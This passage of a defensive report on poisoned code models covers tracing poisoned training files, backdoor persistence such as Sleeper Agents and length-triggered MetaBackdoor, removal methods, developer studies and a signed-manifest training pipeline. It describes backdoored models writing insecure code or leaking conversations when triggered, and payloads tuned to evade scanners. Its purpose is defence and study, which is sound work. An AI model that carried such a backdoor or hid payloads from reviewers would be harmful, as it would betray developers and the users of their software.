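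The trace also requires the exact files used in training. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the pages may have changed since. An organisation that downloaded a finished adapter has no training files to search. Li and colleagues' malicious loading script created its examples in memory, so they never existed as files.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the judge can tell a planted file from a clean one with the same bad coding practice. In tests with 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.00 because these are less than 0.1% of the 80,000 clean files. But the judge saw only about 480 clean files in each trace and flagged 5% to 15% of them. Even if it found all 20 poisoned files, they made up only 22% to 44% of the files it flagged.

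Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three weaknesses are common in harmless code, and that GPT-4.1 both wrote the summary and judged the files. If the summary describes the weakness too broadly, the same model may not detect the error when it applies the summary.

Losing 72 clean files out of 80,000 does little harm to the model, and those that contain insecure code are no loss. Wrongly accusing the people who wrote them is more serious, and records of origin help staff avoid it. If 20 of 70 flagged files came from one account in the same week and the other 50 each came from a different project, staff should investigate that account first. They should also remove everything else it contributed, because a trace finds only files related to the reported payload. When the team planted four attacks in the same training set and reported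 one, CodeTracer correctly identified only the files behind that attack. A model retrained after removing only those files would still have three backdoors.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Training the model further on good code may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code normally and exploitable code when the prompt stated a certain year, and the backdoor survived standard safety training. As *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* recounts, it persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. It remained even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

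*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reaches a similar result using the length of the input as the trigger, which no text filter can detect. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, 90 poisoned examples could be enough to plant the backdoor. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

A trigger of this kind could affect a coding assistant during ordinary work, because a conversation or an open file may grow past the critical length. In one demonstration, once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens, a model tried to email it to an outsider in 75% of trials. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the failures Help Net Security describes are leaks of data and instructions rather than insecure code. A defender who suspects such a backdoor can make the same request in short and long prompts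 and compare the answers.

Clean training has worked in other experiments. The table shows its results in three studies that used it as a baseline for their own removal methods. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that adds a harmless marker line to code. The other two studies, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* by Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

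| Study | Model | Later training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama | Ordinary fine-tuning | 43% | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 29% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 0% |
| *Defense Against LLM Backdoors* | Llama 3.1 | Examples of safe answers | 81% | 53% |
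| *Defense Against LLM Backdoors* | Qwen2.5 | Examples of safe answers | 68% | 1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, random string as trigger | Llama 3.1 | Refusals of harmful requests | 84% | 58% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, sentence structure as trigger | Llama 3.1 | Refusals of harmful requests | 78% | 24% |

This is partly because clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes. Training on an unrelated task may cause few of the changes that weaken it. Examples that correct the bad behaviour are more likely to affect the backdoor, which fits Souly and colleagues' success with a few targeted examples.

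But the table also shows that the same type of clean training had very different effects across models and triggers. Training on safe answers almost removed the backdoor from Qwen2.5 but left most of it in Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1, training on refusals worked much better against one trigger than against another.

How the backdoor got into the model may matter too. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process and tried to build backdoors that might last, while Souly and colleagues only inserted a limited number of poisoned samples. But a persistent backdoor doesn't require full control, because Hu and colleagues' attacker planted only web documents and the backdoor survived three clean stages.

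An organisation therefore can't rely on a fixed number of clean examples as a safe rule. It has to measure their effect, which it can do after a report because staff have a prompt to test. Without that prompt, they can't tell whether a backdoor has disappeared or just hasn't been triggered.

### Diluting, pruning and training out a backdoor

The three studies in the table each propose a removal method that goes further than clean training.

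Chen and colleagues dilute the backdoor by mixing the suspect model with a clean one. The defender takes the original base weights and trains an adapter on a small set of clean examples, about 10% of the training data in most tests. The defender then adds the adapter to the base weights and merges the result with the suspect model. The simplest version takes a weighted average of each pair of parameters:

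$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

With $t = 0.5$, a parameter of 0.2 in the clean model and 0.8 in the suspect one becomes 0.5. By default, Lethe uses a related formula that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to the prompt, but in tests on classifying text, merging accounted for nearly all of the effect. The training took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for ordinary fine-tuning.

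Lethe has the advantage of a test on code, although the payload was only a marker line. It wasn't clearly the best method in that test. CleanGen, an older defence that intervenes while the model is generating output, reduced attack success rates on the same three models to 0%, 1% and 0% without lowering coding scores. Lethe also depends on clean base weights, because merging won't dilute a backdoor that both models contain. An attacker who anticipates the merging can also prepare for it. When this was tested on text classification, between 9% and 15% of attacks still succeeded.

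*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* weakens individual neurons, the small units that carry out a model's computation. Its method, DeCNIP, first searches for a short string that makes the model answer harmful requests as if they were harmless. The string doesn't have to be the attacker's trigger. DeCNIP then compares the neurons' activity with and without the string, and uses a small factor to scale down the weights of those that react most strongly. It changes about 0.1% of the neurons on average. The factor can't be too small, because switching the neurons off almost completely caused coding and conversation scores to fall sharply.

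DeCNIP relies on the contrast between refusing and complying. A code model doesn't normally refuse to write a database query, so a backdoor that makes the query insecure doesn't create that contrast. A reported prompt might supply the missing cue, but the method would need adapting and testing.

Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor and then train it out. The defender chooses a dummy trigger and trains the model to respond to it with the same kind of bad behaviour the attacker wanted. In a second round, the defender trains the model to give good answers when the dummy trigger appears. In the main experiments, each round used 200 examples with the dummy trigger, and the first also included examples of refusals, to protect the model's safety training.

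The unknown backdoor weakens along with the dummy one because the two seem to use similar mechanisms in the model. The team measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the changes by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a made-up word and a biblical writing style.

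The method fails if the defender guesses the attacker's aim wrongly. A dummy that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Once a bad completion has been reported, the defender knows the aim, so the method seems well suited to that situation. Its main experiments don't include insecure code. To use it for that purpose, a defender would have to temporarily teach a model to write vulnerabilities, and that intermediate model should never leave the training machine.

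| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success, before and after | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (Lethe) | Clean base weights and some clean training data | 43% to 0%, 29% to 4% and 10% to 0% on three models writing code | HumanEval scores fell by 0 to 1.2 points, from only 7% to 13% |
| Pruning (DeCNIP) | The model's weights; harmful and harmless requests | 65% to 3% on average over five models | About 97% kept, including on HumanEval |
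| Dummy backdoor | Knowledge of the attacker's aim; examples of bad and good answers | 55–93% to 0–7% on three finished models | Within 4% on Llama and Qwen; 10% to 13% lower on Mistral |

The success rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the backdoors and models differ. Lethe's models solved so few HumanEval problems that their scores could hardly show a real loss of ability. The scores for the dummy backdoor come from GPT-4o's ratings of general conversation, so a code model's owner would need a separate coding test. DeCNIP's results were also less even than its average suggests, since 10% of attacks with the original triggers still succeeded on Llama 2.

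All three methods depend on good examples. When Aghakhani and colleagues attempted a repair, ten poisoned files in the trusted set were enough to keep the attack at full strength.

### Repairing or rebuilding

The alternative to repair is to discard the poisoned weights and train again from the base weights, using a trusted snapshot of the training data. If the organisation trained only a small adapter, this may take no longer than a repair. Mada trained adapters in between 14 minutes and a few hours, and Lethe's repair itself includes training an adapter. In that case rebuilding is the better choice, because the new model is never trained on the poisoned files and there is no doubt about how much of the backdoor is left.

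The organisation must first choose which data snapshot to train the new model on. One from before the poisoned files arrived is safest, but it lacks any code written since. The current snapshot, with the traced files and everything else from the same source removed, keeps the newer code but relies on the trace being nearly complete. If CodeTracer misses one poisoned file in 20, that file may well be too little to recreate the backdoor, but staff should test this.

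They can give the new model the reported prompt 100 times, along with variations of it. If the payload never appears, its true rate for that prompt is probably below 3%, assuming the attempts are independent. They should also repeat the scans for other payloads, since one report reveals only one backdoor.

While the new model trains, developers can go back to an earlier version if it passes the same test with the reported prompt. An older model with no sign of the backdoor is a safer stopgap than a repaired one, whose faults nobody has had time to find.

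If the base weights contain the backdoor, rebuilding from them won't remove it. An organisation that downloaded the weights can switch to another maker's model and repeat its own fine-tuning, which is inconvenient but usually affordable. A company that spent weeks training a very large model on internal code has a stronger reason to try repairing it. The company should not use the repaired model in agents that run code without review, and should replace it at the next full training run.

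## Checking what the model writes: developers given a poisoned assistant

A poisoned model does no harm until somebody accepts or runs its code, so people who review that code can still stop an attack that every earlier check missed. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how well professional developers do this. The experiment predates today's coding agents, and the assistant was a CodeGen model with about six billion parameters, not ChatGPT as the title suggests. But it involved three times as many developers as Yan and colleagues' study, and it compared two kinds of assistant.

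### An experiment with 30 developers

The team began with an online survey of 238 people, about nine in ten of them students. Half said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said they often trusted tools that write code from a description. In a follow-up by email, 92% of those who replied did not know what a poisoning attack was.

For the experiment, the team recruited 30 developers from three companies. They had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 worked in cybersecurity. Ten used a poisoned completion tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Another ten used a poisoned generation tool that wrote whole snippets on request, and the last ten had no assistant. Nobody told the developers that the tools were poisoned.

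The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's network address by running a system command. The poisoned suggestions for these tasks contained four flaws. The table shows how many developers had each flaw in their finished code and, in brackets, how many took it from the poisoned suggestion. One developer without an assistant did not complete the encryption task.

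| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

Altogether, developers adopted the poisoned flaw in 33 of 40 cases with the generation tool and in 13 of 40 with the completion tool. The completion tool did less damage partly because most of its users started from code they had found on the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a finished snippet.

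The results for SQL injection show that poisoning makes little difference where developers would make the mistake anyway. A more serious limitation is that no group had a clean assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant at all. The significance tests also treat each developer's four results as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

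In the interviews afterwards, users of the generation tool said they had mainly checked the code's logic. Four were not confident they understood the code but submitted it once it met the task's requirements. One of the cybersecurity specialists, using the completion tool, first chose a secure encryption mode, then accepted the weak mode while fixing an unrelated error. He told the researchers, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." The specialists as a whole did no better than the other developers.

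Even the developers who resisted a suggestion were not always thinking about security. One who rejected two suggestions doubted that the tool's code would work. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the only participant who edited the insecure code did so because they were generally dissatisfied with how well assistants' code works.

Time pressure and artificial tasks may have made the developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment less careful than usual. But warning developers about security doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would assess the security of their code, yet none produced a fully secure program, with or without the ordinary GitHub Copilot.

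### Reviewing changes that span many files

Assistants now produce much more code at once. Some editors suggest changes in several places or files, and the developer accepts each with a single key. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about these suggestions. Of the developers, 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% skimmed the code or rarely examined it.

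Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 56% inspected the diff (the lines added and removed), 38% used automated tests and 21% asked another developer. More than half found large changes or changes to several files hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual reviews may be less careful than these figures suggest.

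A diff also doesn't show what an agent did while writing the code. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or contacting an outside service, without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, which is not a significant difference. If a backdoor makes the agent run a harmful command, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, reviewing the finished code comes too late to prevent it. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

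An approved payload may also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that an agent may treat a flaw in existing code as a template for new code. Even a clean model could copy the payload this way.

### A correct fix with an added line

For patches like those in AISLE's kernel test, passing tests confirm only that the fix works, so the reviewer also has to ask what each added line is for and whether the request called for it.

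Many developers already watch for oversized changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked, and 57% paid extra attention to unnecessary size or complexity in pull requests with a lot of machine-written code. One extra line is easier to miss than an unrequested new file. Organisations can make such a line more visible by keeping each bug fix in a separate change that doesn't reformat or tidy other code.

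A program could help by deleting one added line at a time and running the tests again. If the tests still pass, the reviewer asks why the line is there. This should have singled out AISLE's log message, because the bug stays fixed without it. A patch with 20 added lines needs 20 extra test runs, which may be too slow for a large project. The method would flag harmless logging and error handling that no test covers, and it would not find a weak encryption mode, since the program needs that line to work.

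For such payloads, reviewers need to check security-sensitive choices directly. Three checks would cover most of the flaws in the completion experiments: where encryption keys come from, how user input reaches a database or system command, and whether a connection verifies the other side's certificate. A named reviewer who knows the relevant library could approve these changes, while ordinary reviewers handle the rest.

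### Automatic checks before a merge

Automatic checks can run on every change, however large, and at this stage they can cover the whole program.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known weaknesses, such as SQL injection or an obsolete encryption mode | Flaws without a rule; payloads disguised to pass the scanner |
| Approved package list | New dependencies that nobody has reviewed | Harmful code in the change itself; an approved package that has gone bad |
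| Flag for new network addresses | Code that visibly contacts an unfamiliar server | Leaks through a permitted service; addresses that appear only when the program runs |
| Flag for run-time execution and signs of obscure code | Encoded commands; programs that build or download code and then run it | Readable insecure code |
| Tests in a sandbox | Code that contacts a server or reads unexpected files during the test | Behaviour that the tests never reach; most insecure settings |

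The package list should specify versions as well as names, since Shai-Hulud spread through new versions of familiar packages. Someone has to review requests for new packages, and developers will look for ways around the list if reviews take weeks. Flags for network addresses and run-time execution take less work to operate when they apply only to lines that a change adds. A program's existing connection to a payment service then raises no flag, but a new address in a date-formatting function does.

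A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code. It should contain no real passwords, access keys or customer data, and should record every attempt to use the network. The tests may not trigger a payload, but if they do, it has nothing valuable to steal. An agent needs the same isolation throughout its session, because it can run a payload before anyone proposes a merge.

A clean scan is weak evidence that code is safe because a scanner consistently misses some payloads, so repeating the scan doesn't help. If one change in 1,000 contained a payload and the scanner caught half of the payloads, a clean result would reduce the chance of a payload only to about one in 2,000. A clean result is almost no evidence if the attacker has already tested the payload against that scanner, as in CodeBreaker.

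An alarm is also weak evidence of poisoning, because coding agents often write flawed code anyway. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of five coding agents with five language models on 105 programming tasks in C and C++. The best combination wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. The organisation should fix each flaw whatever its origin, and record the prompt and model version with it. It can then notice when a new version has more of a certain weakness, and start a trace if needed.

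When a scanner's warning concerns security, a person or a different model should make the repair, rather than the model that wrote the code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) cites research in which warnings from CodeQL helped models repair insecure code, but repeated attempts by a poisoned model could end in code that is still insecure but that the scanner no longer flags.

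### Weakening a trigger while the model writes

An organisation that runs its own model can also intervene before the code is complete. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A backdoor in a chip design is especially serious because nobody can patch a finished chip.

The defence assumes that an attacker will hide the trigger in words about style or quality, such as a request for clean or efficient code, because they don't affect what the circuit must do. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters removes these words and keeps the functional requirements. For every token, the code model then calculates two sets of scores, one from the full request and one from the shortened request. The defence combines them:

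$$\ell = \ell_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{short}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{short},i})^2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of scores for all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, $D$ measures how far the two lists differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence, normally 1.5. When $D = 0.1$, the lists are similar and the difference between them keeps 86% of its size, so the full request still largely determines the code. When $D = 2$, only 5% of the difference remains, so a payload token that scores 9 with the full request and 3 with the shortened one ends up at 3.3.

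The team poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for three models with seven billion parameters and tried three types of trigger. The payload secretly stored the circuit's input without changing what the circuit did, so the circuit still passed every functional test. On a set of 156 tasks, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time without the defence and 2.2% with it. When GPT-5 rewrote the requests instead, they succeeded 23.9% of the time. On a second set of 56 tasks, the paper gives the success rate with the defence as 1.4% in one place and 2.6% in another.

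The defence didn't reduce the average share of tasks that the models solved. CodeLlama improved by 8.9 percentage points on the larger set, but this gain is doubtful because the comparison seems to leave some tasks out. CodeLlama's results with the defence fit totals of 132 or 84 tasks rather than 156.

The paper also proves that a trigger can raise a payload token's score by at most about 0.25 at the normal setting. The proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as this rise, but $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can stay small even when one token's score rises a lot. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence for the defence than the theoretical limit.

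Two engineers judged 100 of the shortened requests and found that 3% had lost important functional information. The team acknowledges that a trigger that looks like a functional requirement would survive the shortening. When the team discarded the whole description, leaving only the circuit's inputs and outputs, the attacks failed completely, but the Qwen model's success rate on the tasks fell from 45.9% to 17.1%.

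The method may also work for software when a developer asks for a function in a sentence or two and the trigger is an irrelevant phrase. It would need a new shortening model, and that model would have to keep the word "secure" when it is a real requirement, as it may be in a software request. Completion in an editor is a worse fit, because there is usually no written request to shorten. The triggers in AISLE's test and in the work by Tran and colleagues were in the code, which the model needs to see. If the poisoning has no trigger, the original and shortened requests will both lead to the payload and the scores won't differ.

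### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review code without any change to the model that writes it, and many projects already do this. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collected 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 Python projects on GitHub.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, measured how many vulnerabilities such reviewers find. They gave eight recent models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The weakest model found 32.5% of the flaws and the best found 78.1%. GLM 5.3, from the family of downloadable models mentioned earlier, was among the four best, so an organisation may not need to send its code outside for a good review.

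These flaws were accidental, and a flaw that an attacker has disguised may be harder to find. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. A person who followed up such a comment might still find the flaw. A rule that allows a merge once the developer has dealt with the model's comments would often leave it in place.

The same paper also cites research showing that persuasive descriptions of changes bias models' security reviews. The reviewing model should therefore first see the code and its surroundings without the writing model's explanation. Leaving out the developer's prompt also keeps any trigger phrase in it from reaching the reviewing model, although a trigger in the code would still reach it.

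Combining several reviewers helps less than their separate scores suggest. The four best models each found about three in four flaws. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss only about one of the 265 flaws (0.4%), but all eight models missed the same 23. Their mistakes are therefore far from independent. This doesn't prove that the models learned the same blind spots from shared training data, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

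Training the writing and reviewing models on shared data could make their failures overlap more. A model that has seen an insecure pattern many times in apparently normal code may be less likely to flag it. Basic and Giaretta (2026), in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, warn that problems in training data can affect a model's ability to detect and fix vulnerabilities as well as the code it writes. It is not yet known how often the same poisoned data would compromise both models.

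The risk is greatest when the same model writes and reviews the code, because a trigger in the code could affect it both times. Two models with different base weights also lose some independence if the organisation fine-tunes both on the same internal repositories. The reviewer should therefore come from a different maker and not be fine-tuned on the organisation's code, even if it knows less about local conventions as a result. Models from different makers may still have learned from the same public repositories and web pages, or from answers written by the same third model.

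An organisation can measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap on its own code before it chooses one. It could give both candidates the same 100 changes with known flaws, including some correct fixes with an unnecessary line. Suppose each misses 25 flaws. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss about six of the same flaws. If they miss 20 of the same flaws, the second reviewer finds only five that the first one missed.

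## Official guidance turned into one pipeline

Running all these checks takes several teams, so an organisation has to decide who does what, in which order, and what happens when a check fails. Official guidance on AI security helps with the record-keeping but contains very little about code models.

### What the guidance recommends

OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning lists ten short measures. *AI Data Security* (2025) is much more detailed and covers both on-premises systems and cloud services. The American National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and defences for NIST, the American standards institute. New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries released the newest of the four documents,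 *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes it as a revised and expanded edition of an earlier publication.

OWASP also revised its list of the ten main risks in 2026, moving poisoning from fourth place to fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking covers every kind of language-model application, so the lower place means little for an organisation that trains its own model.

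All this guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to use the NSA document. NIST's document has no legal force and doesn't replace existing laws or regulations. An organisation therefore has to find out separately what the law, its regulators and its customers' contracts require.

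| Recommendation | Specific enough to check? | What the owner of a code model still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the raw data and discard downloads that don't match (NSA) | Yes | Little, since a hash works the same way for code |
| Have people sign the changes they make to the data (NSA) | Yes | Whether signed commits are enough |
| Abort training if the database fails its certificate check (NSA) | Yes | Who investigates |
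| Keep a registry of approved model versions (NCSC-NZ) | Yes | Which tests a version has to pass |
| Quarantine outside data and test it on isolated systems (NCSC-NZ) | Partly | Which tests to run on code |
| Use anomaly detection to remove poisoned data (NSA, OWASP) | No | The method and how strict to make it |
| Monitor training loss for signs of poisoning (OWASP) | No | Which changes count as suspicious |

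OWASP's 2025 entry, the NSA document and the March 2026 guidance don't discuss code models. Vassilev and colleagues mention them once in their account of supply-chain attacks, as an example of what poisoning can do. NCSC-NZ recommends static analysis for the software around a model, but not for the code the model learns from or writes.

Some of the advice also suits code models poorly. The NSA suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but doubling the clean data barely weakened the attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues tested. The NSA also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign of ordinary drift, but a model with a backdoor may show no change until the trigger appears in its input. Watching the training loss, as OWASP advises, would not have exposed the loading script by Li and colleagues,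 because the loss looked normal. Four of the NSA's ten general practices (encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion) mainly keep data secret and do nothing about a poisoned file that staff have already accepted.

For downloaded models, the NSA recommends asking the maker to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a maker who never looked for poison could honestly sign one. A description of how the maker filtered the data, with test results, would be more useful, and the NSA recommends that too, where possible.

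Vassilev and colleagues are more open about the limits of defences, noting that most defences against backdoors were built for image classifiers and that filtering works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm its output can do. This advice suits code models well, because an organisation can inspect code before running it.

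The documents contain little evidence about how often poisoning happens. NCSC-NZ states that attackers are already poisoning training data but describes no specific case. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's email spam filter and a malware classification service. None was a code model, but all three kept learning from material outsiders sent them, much as a code model does if its owner retrains it on logged completions.

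### Records that make a training run checkable

A dataset manifest lists every file in the training set. For each file, it should give the path, the hash, the repository and commit it came from, the person who approved it and the date. The training program recomputes the hashes just before it starts and compares the results with the manifest. Here is a small example with invented hashes, cut to four characters (real ones usually have 64):

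| File | Hash at approval | Hash before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `billing/invoice.py` | 9f2a | 9f2a | Match |
| `auth/session.py` | 71bd | c508 | Someone has changed the file, so training stops |
| `tools/extra.py` | None | 3d77 | The file isn't in the manifest, so training stops |
| `util/dates.py` | e604 | e604 | Match, although the file already contained a payload at approval |

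The last file passes because the check only compares the file with its earlier state and can't show whether that state was safe. The 20 poisoned files that survived every admission rule in the earlier example would all match their entries every time. NCSC-NZ gives the same warning about changes made before a source publishes its data.

The manifest also has to cover the training pairs made from the source files. IBM's pipeline cut its source files into 200,000 pairs, and an intruder could alter the pairs while leaving the files untouched. The NSA recommends storing each lasting change to an item as a new entry. For code, every training pair should have its own hash and a reference to its source file. If staff later discover a hostile account, they can look up every pair that came from it.

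An intruder who can edit both the data and the manifest can replace the old hashes, so two people should sign the finished manifest with keys on separate machines. One is responsible for the data and the other for security, and neither runs the training. With this separation of duties, an intruder with a single stolen account can't both alter the data and approve the change. It adds some delay, and it fails if the second person signs without checking the manifest.

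NSA also recommends an append-only ledger, a record to which people can add entries but in which they can't secretly change old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash when computing each new one:

$$L_k = H(L_{k-1} \,\Vert\, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the two pieces of text are joined before hashing. If someone alters entry 3 in a ledger of ten, the recorded hashes from entry 3 onwards will no longer match hashes recomputed from the entries. An administrator could hide the change by replacing all the recorded hashes with recomputed ones, so the security team should keep its own copy of the latest hash.

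Perfect records of the data don't protect against malicious training software. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* warns that data-processing libraries, or the training framework itself, could gain access to the data or the model's parameters. The training machine should have no internet connection and read-only access to the data. Staff should fix the versions of all its software, then record and hash the software as they do the data. The machine should also not run unreviewed scripts from a model's publisher, because an attack like Li and colleagues' would leave every data hash unchanged.

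After training, the organisation should keep the exact data, the settings, the software versions and the weights. Without the data, nobody can trace a bad completion back to its source. Storage costs little when the organisation trains an adapter, because it needs only one copy of the base weights. For an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that copy takes up about 16 gigabytes, and 7,000 source files of 10 kilobytes each take up 70 megabytes.

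Repeating a training run with the same data may produce slightly different weights, because training involves randomness and parallel processors can add numbers in a different order. A different hash after a second run therefore does not prove tampering. Comparing how the two models behave is a better check.

Old snapshots can also contain passwords or code that the organisation has since deleted, so it should limit access to them. If staff have to remove a file, they can delete its content but keep its hash and a record of its origin.

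### One design, stage by stage

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which admitted 7,000 of its 20,000 files, makes payment software. Every three months it trains a new adapter for an open model with eight billion parameters. It could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Control | Owner | Evidence kept | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Get the maker's original in a safe format; check hash and signature; scan the model | Platform team | Hashes, signature, scan results | A mismatch, or an alarm that nobody has explained |
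| Data selection | Apply the admission rules | Owner of each repository | Manifest of source files | A file without a recorded origin or reviewer |
| Screening | Run static analysis and checks for obscure code on whole files | Security team | Tool versions, findings, decisions | An unresolved finding |
| Approval | Freeze the training pairs and sign their manifest | Data lead and security lead | Two signatures in the ledger | A missing signature |
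| Training | Use the locked environment; check hashes before and after | Training engineer | Settings, software versions, logs, hash of the new adapter | A mismatch, or an attempt to reach the network |
| Testing | Compare the new model with the base model; scan it again | Testers who didn't train it | Prompts, answers, scores | Too much insecure code, or a recovered payload |
| Release | Register the tested version and offer it to one team first | Head of developer tools | Approval and the previous version | An adapter whose hash differs from the tested one |
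| Use | Check code before merging; collect reports of bad suggestions | Development teams | Model version for each tagged change | A confirmed payload, after which the company withdraws the model |

If an intruder steals the training engineer's password and adds 30 files to the approved data, the hash check stops the run. If he rewrites the manifest to match, the signatures are no longer valid. If he changes the adapter after testing, its hash won't match the registered version.

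He could also send the same 30 files through an ordinary code review and wait a month. If a colleague approves them, they enter the next manifest with a correct origin and two valid signatures. From then on, only screening, testing and the checks before a merge can stop the attack. The records would still help the company find all 30 files after it discovered one.

"Too much insecure code" needs a number, and the company should choose it before anyone sees the results. Suppose the testers give 300 security-sensitive prompts to both models, and the base model writes insecure code on 15 of them. A rough test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

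$$z = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' shares of insecure answers, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $n$ is the number of prompts. If the new model gives 27 insecure answers, $z$ is 1.9; one more puts it just over 2, and the company holds the release. If fine-tuning made no difference, a model would fail this test about 2% of the time by chance. The company's own bad habits could also cause a failure, in which case it should still clean the data before releasing anything. The test won't detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts.

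Deadlines will tempt people to waive these limits. The training engineer shouldn't be able to waive one alone, since delays usually hurt the engineer most. The data lead and the security lead could grant an exception together, with a written reason and an end date. Nobody should be able to grant an exception for a hash mismatch, because repeating a short training run takes less work than finding out how an altered file changed the model.

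### A version for a small team

A company with eight developers can't fill all these roles. It can still download the original weights in a safe format and train only on code its own staff wrote, leaving out vendored libraries, completion logs and web pages. The NSA advises against using web-crawled data for any organisation that can't check it properly.

A short program can create the manifest, and a second developer can approve it like a code change. The team then trains with the network disconnected, saves everything on a drive that the training account can't write to, and compares the new model with the base model on about 100 prompts. The team can skip the ledger, and may skip trigger scanning if the base model's weights come directly from a well-known maker. The same person will probably train and test the model, so the second developer should at least choose the prompts and read the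 answers.

The controls are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a company of any size that already uses Git and static analysis. The times are estimates.

1. Leave out data that the model doesn't need. This takes about an hour and reduces the work of every later check.
2. Use original weights in a safe format and record their hashes, which takes another hour or so.
3. Create the manifest and keep a full copy of each run. Writing the program takes about a day.
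4. Require a second approver, who needs an hour or two per release.
5. Lock down the training environment. This takes a few days to set up, and developers lose some convenience.
6. Run static analysis on the training files. The tools are already there, but somebody has to go through the findings.
7. Write the security prompts and compare the models. The first set may take a week, and later releases can reuse it.
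8. Scan for hidden payloads and triggers. CodeScan can need up to six hours for each weakness, and staff have to investigate the alarms.
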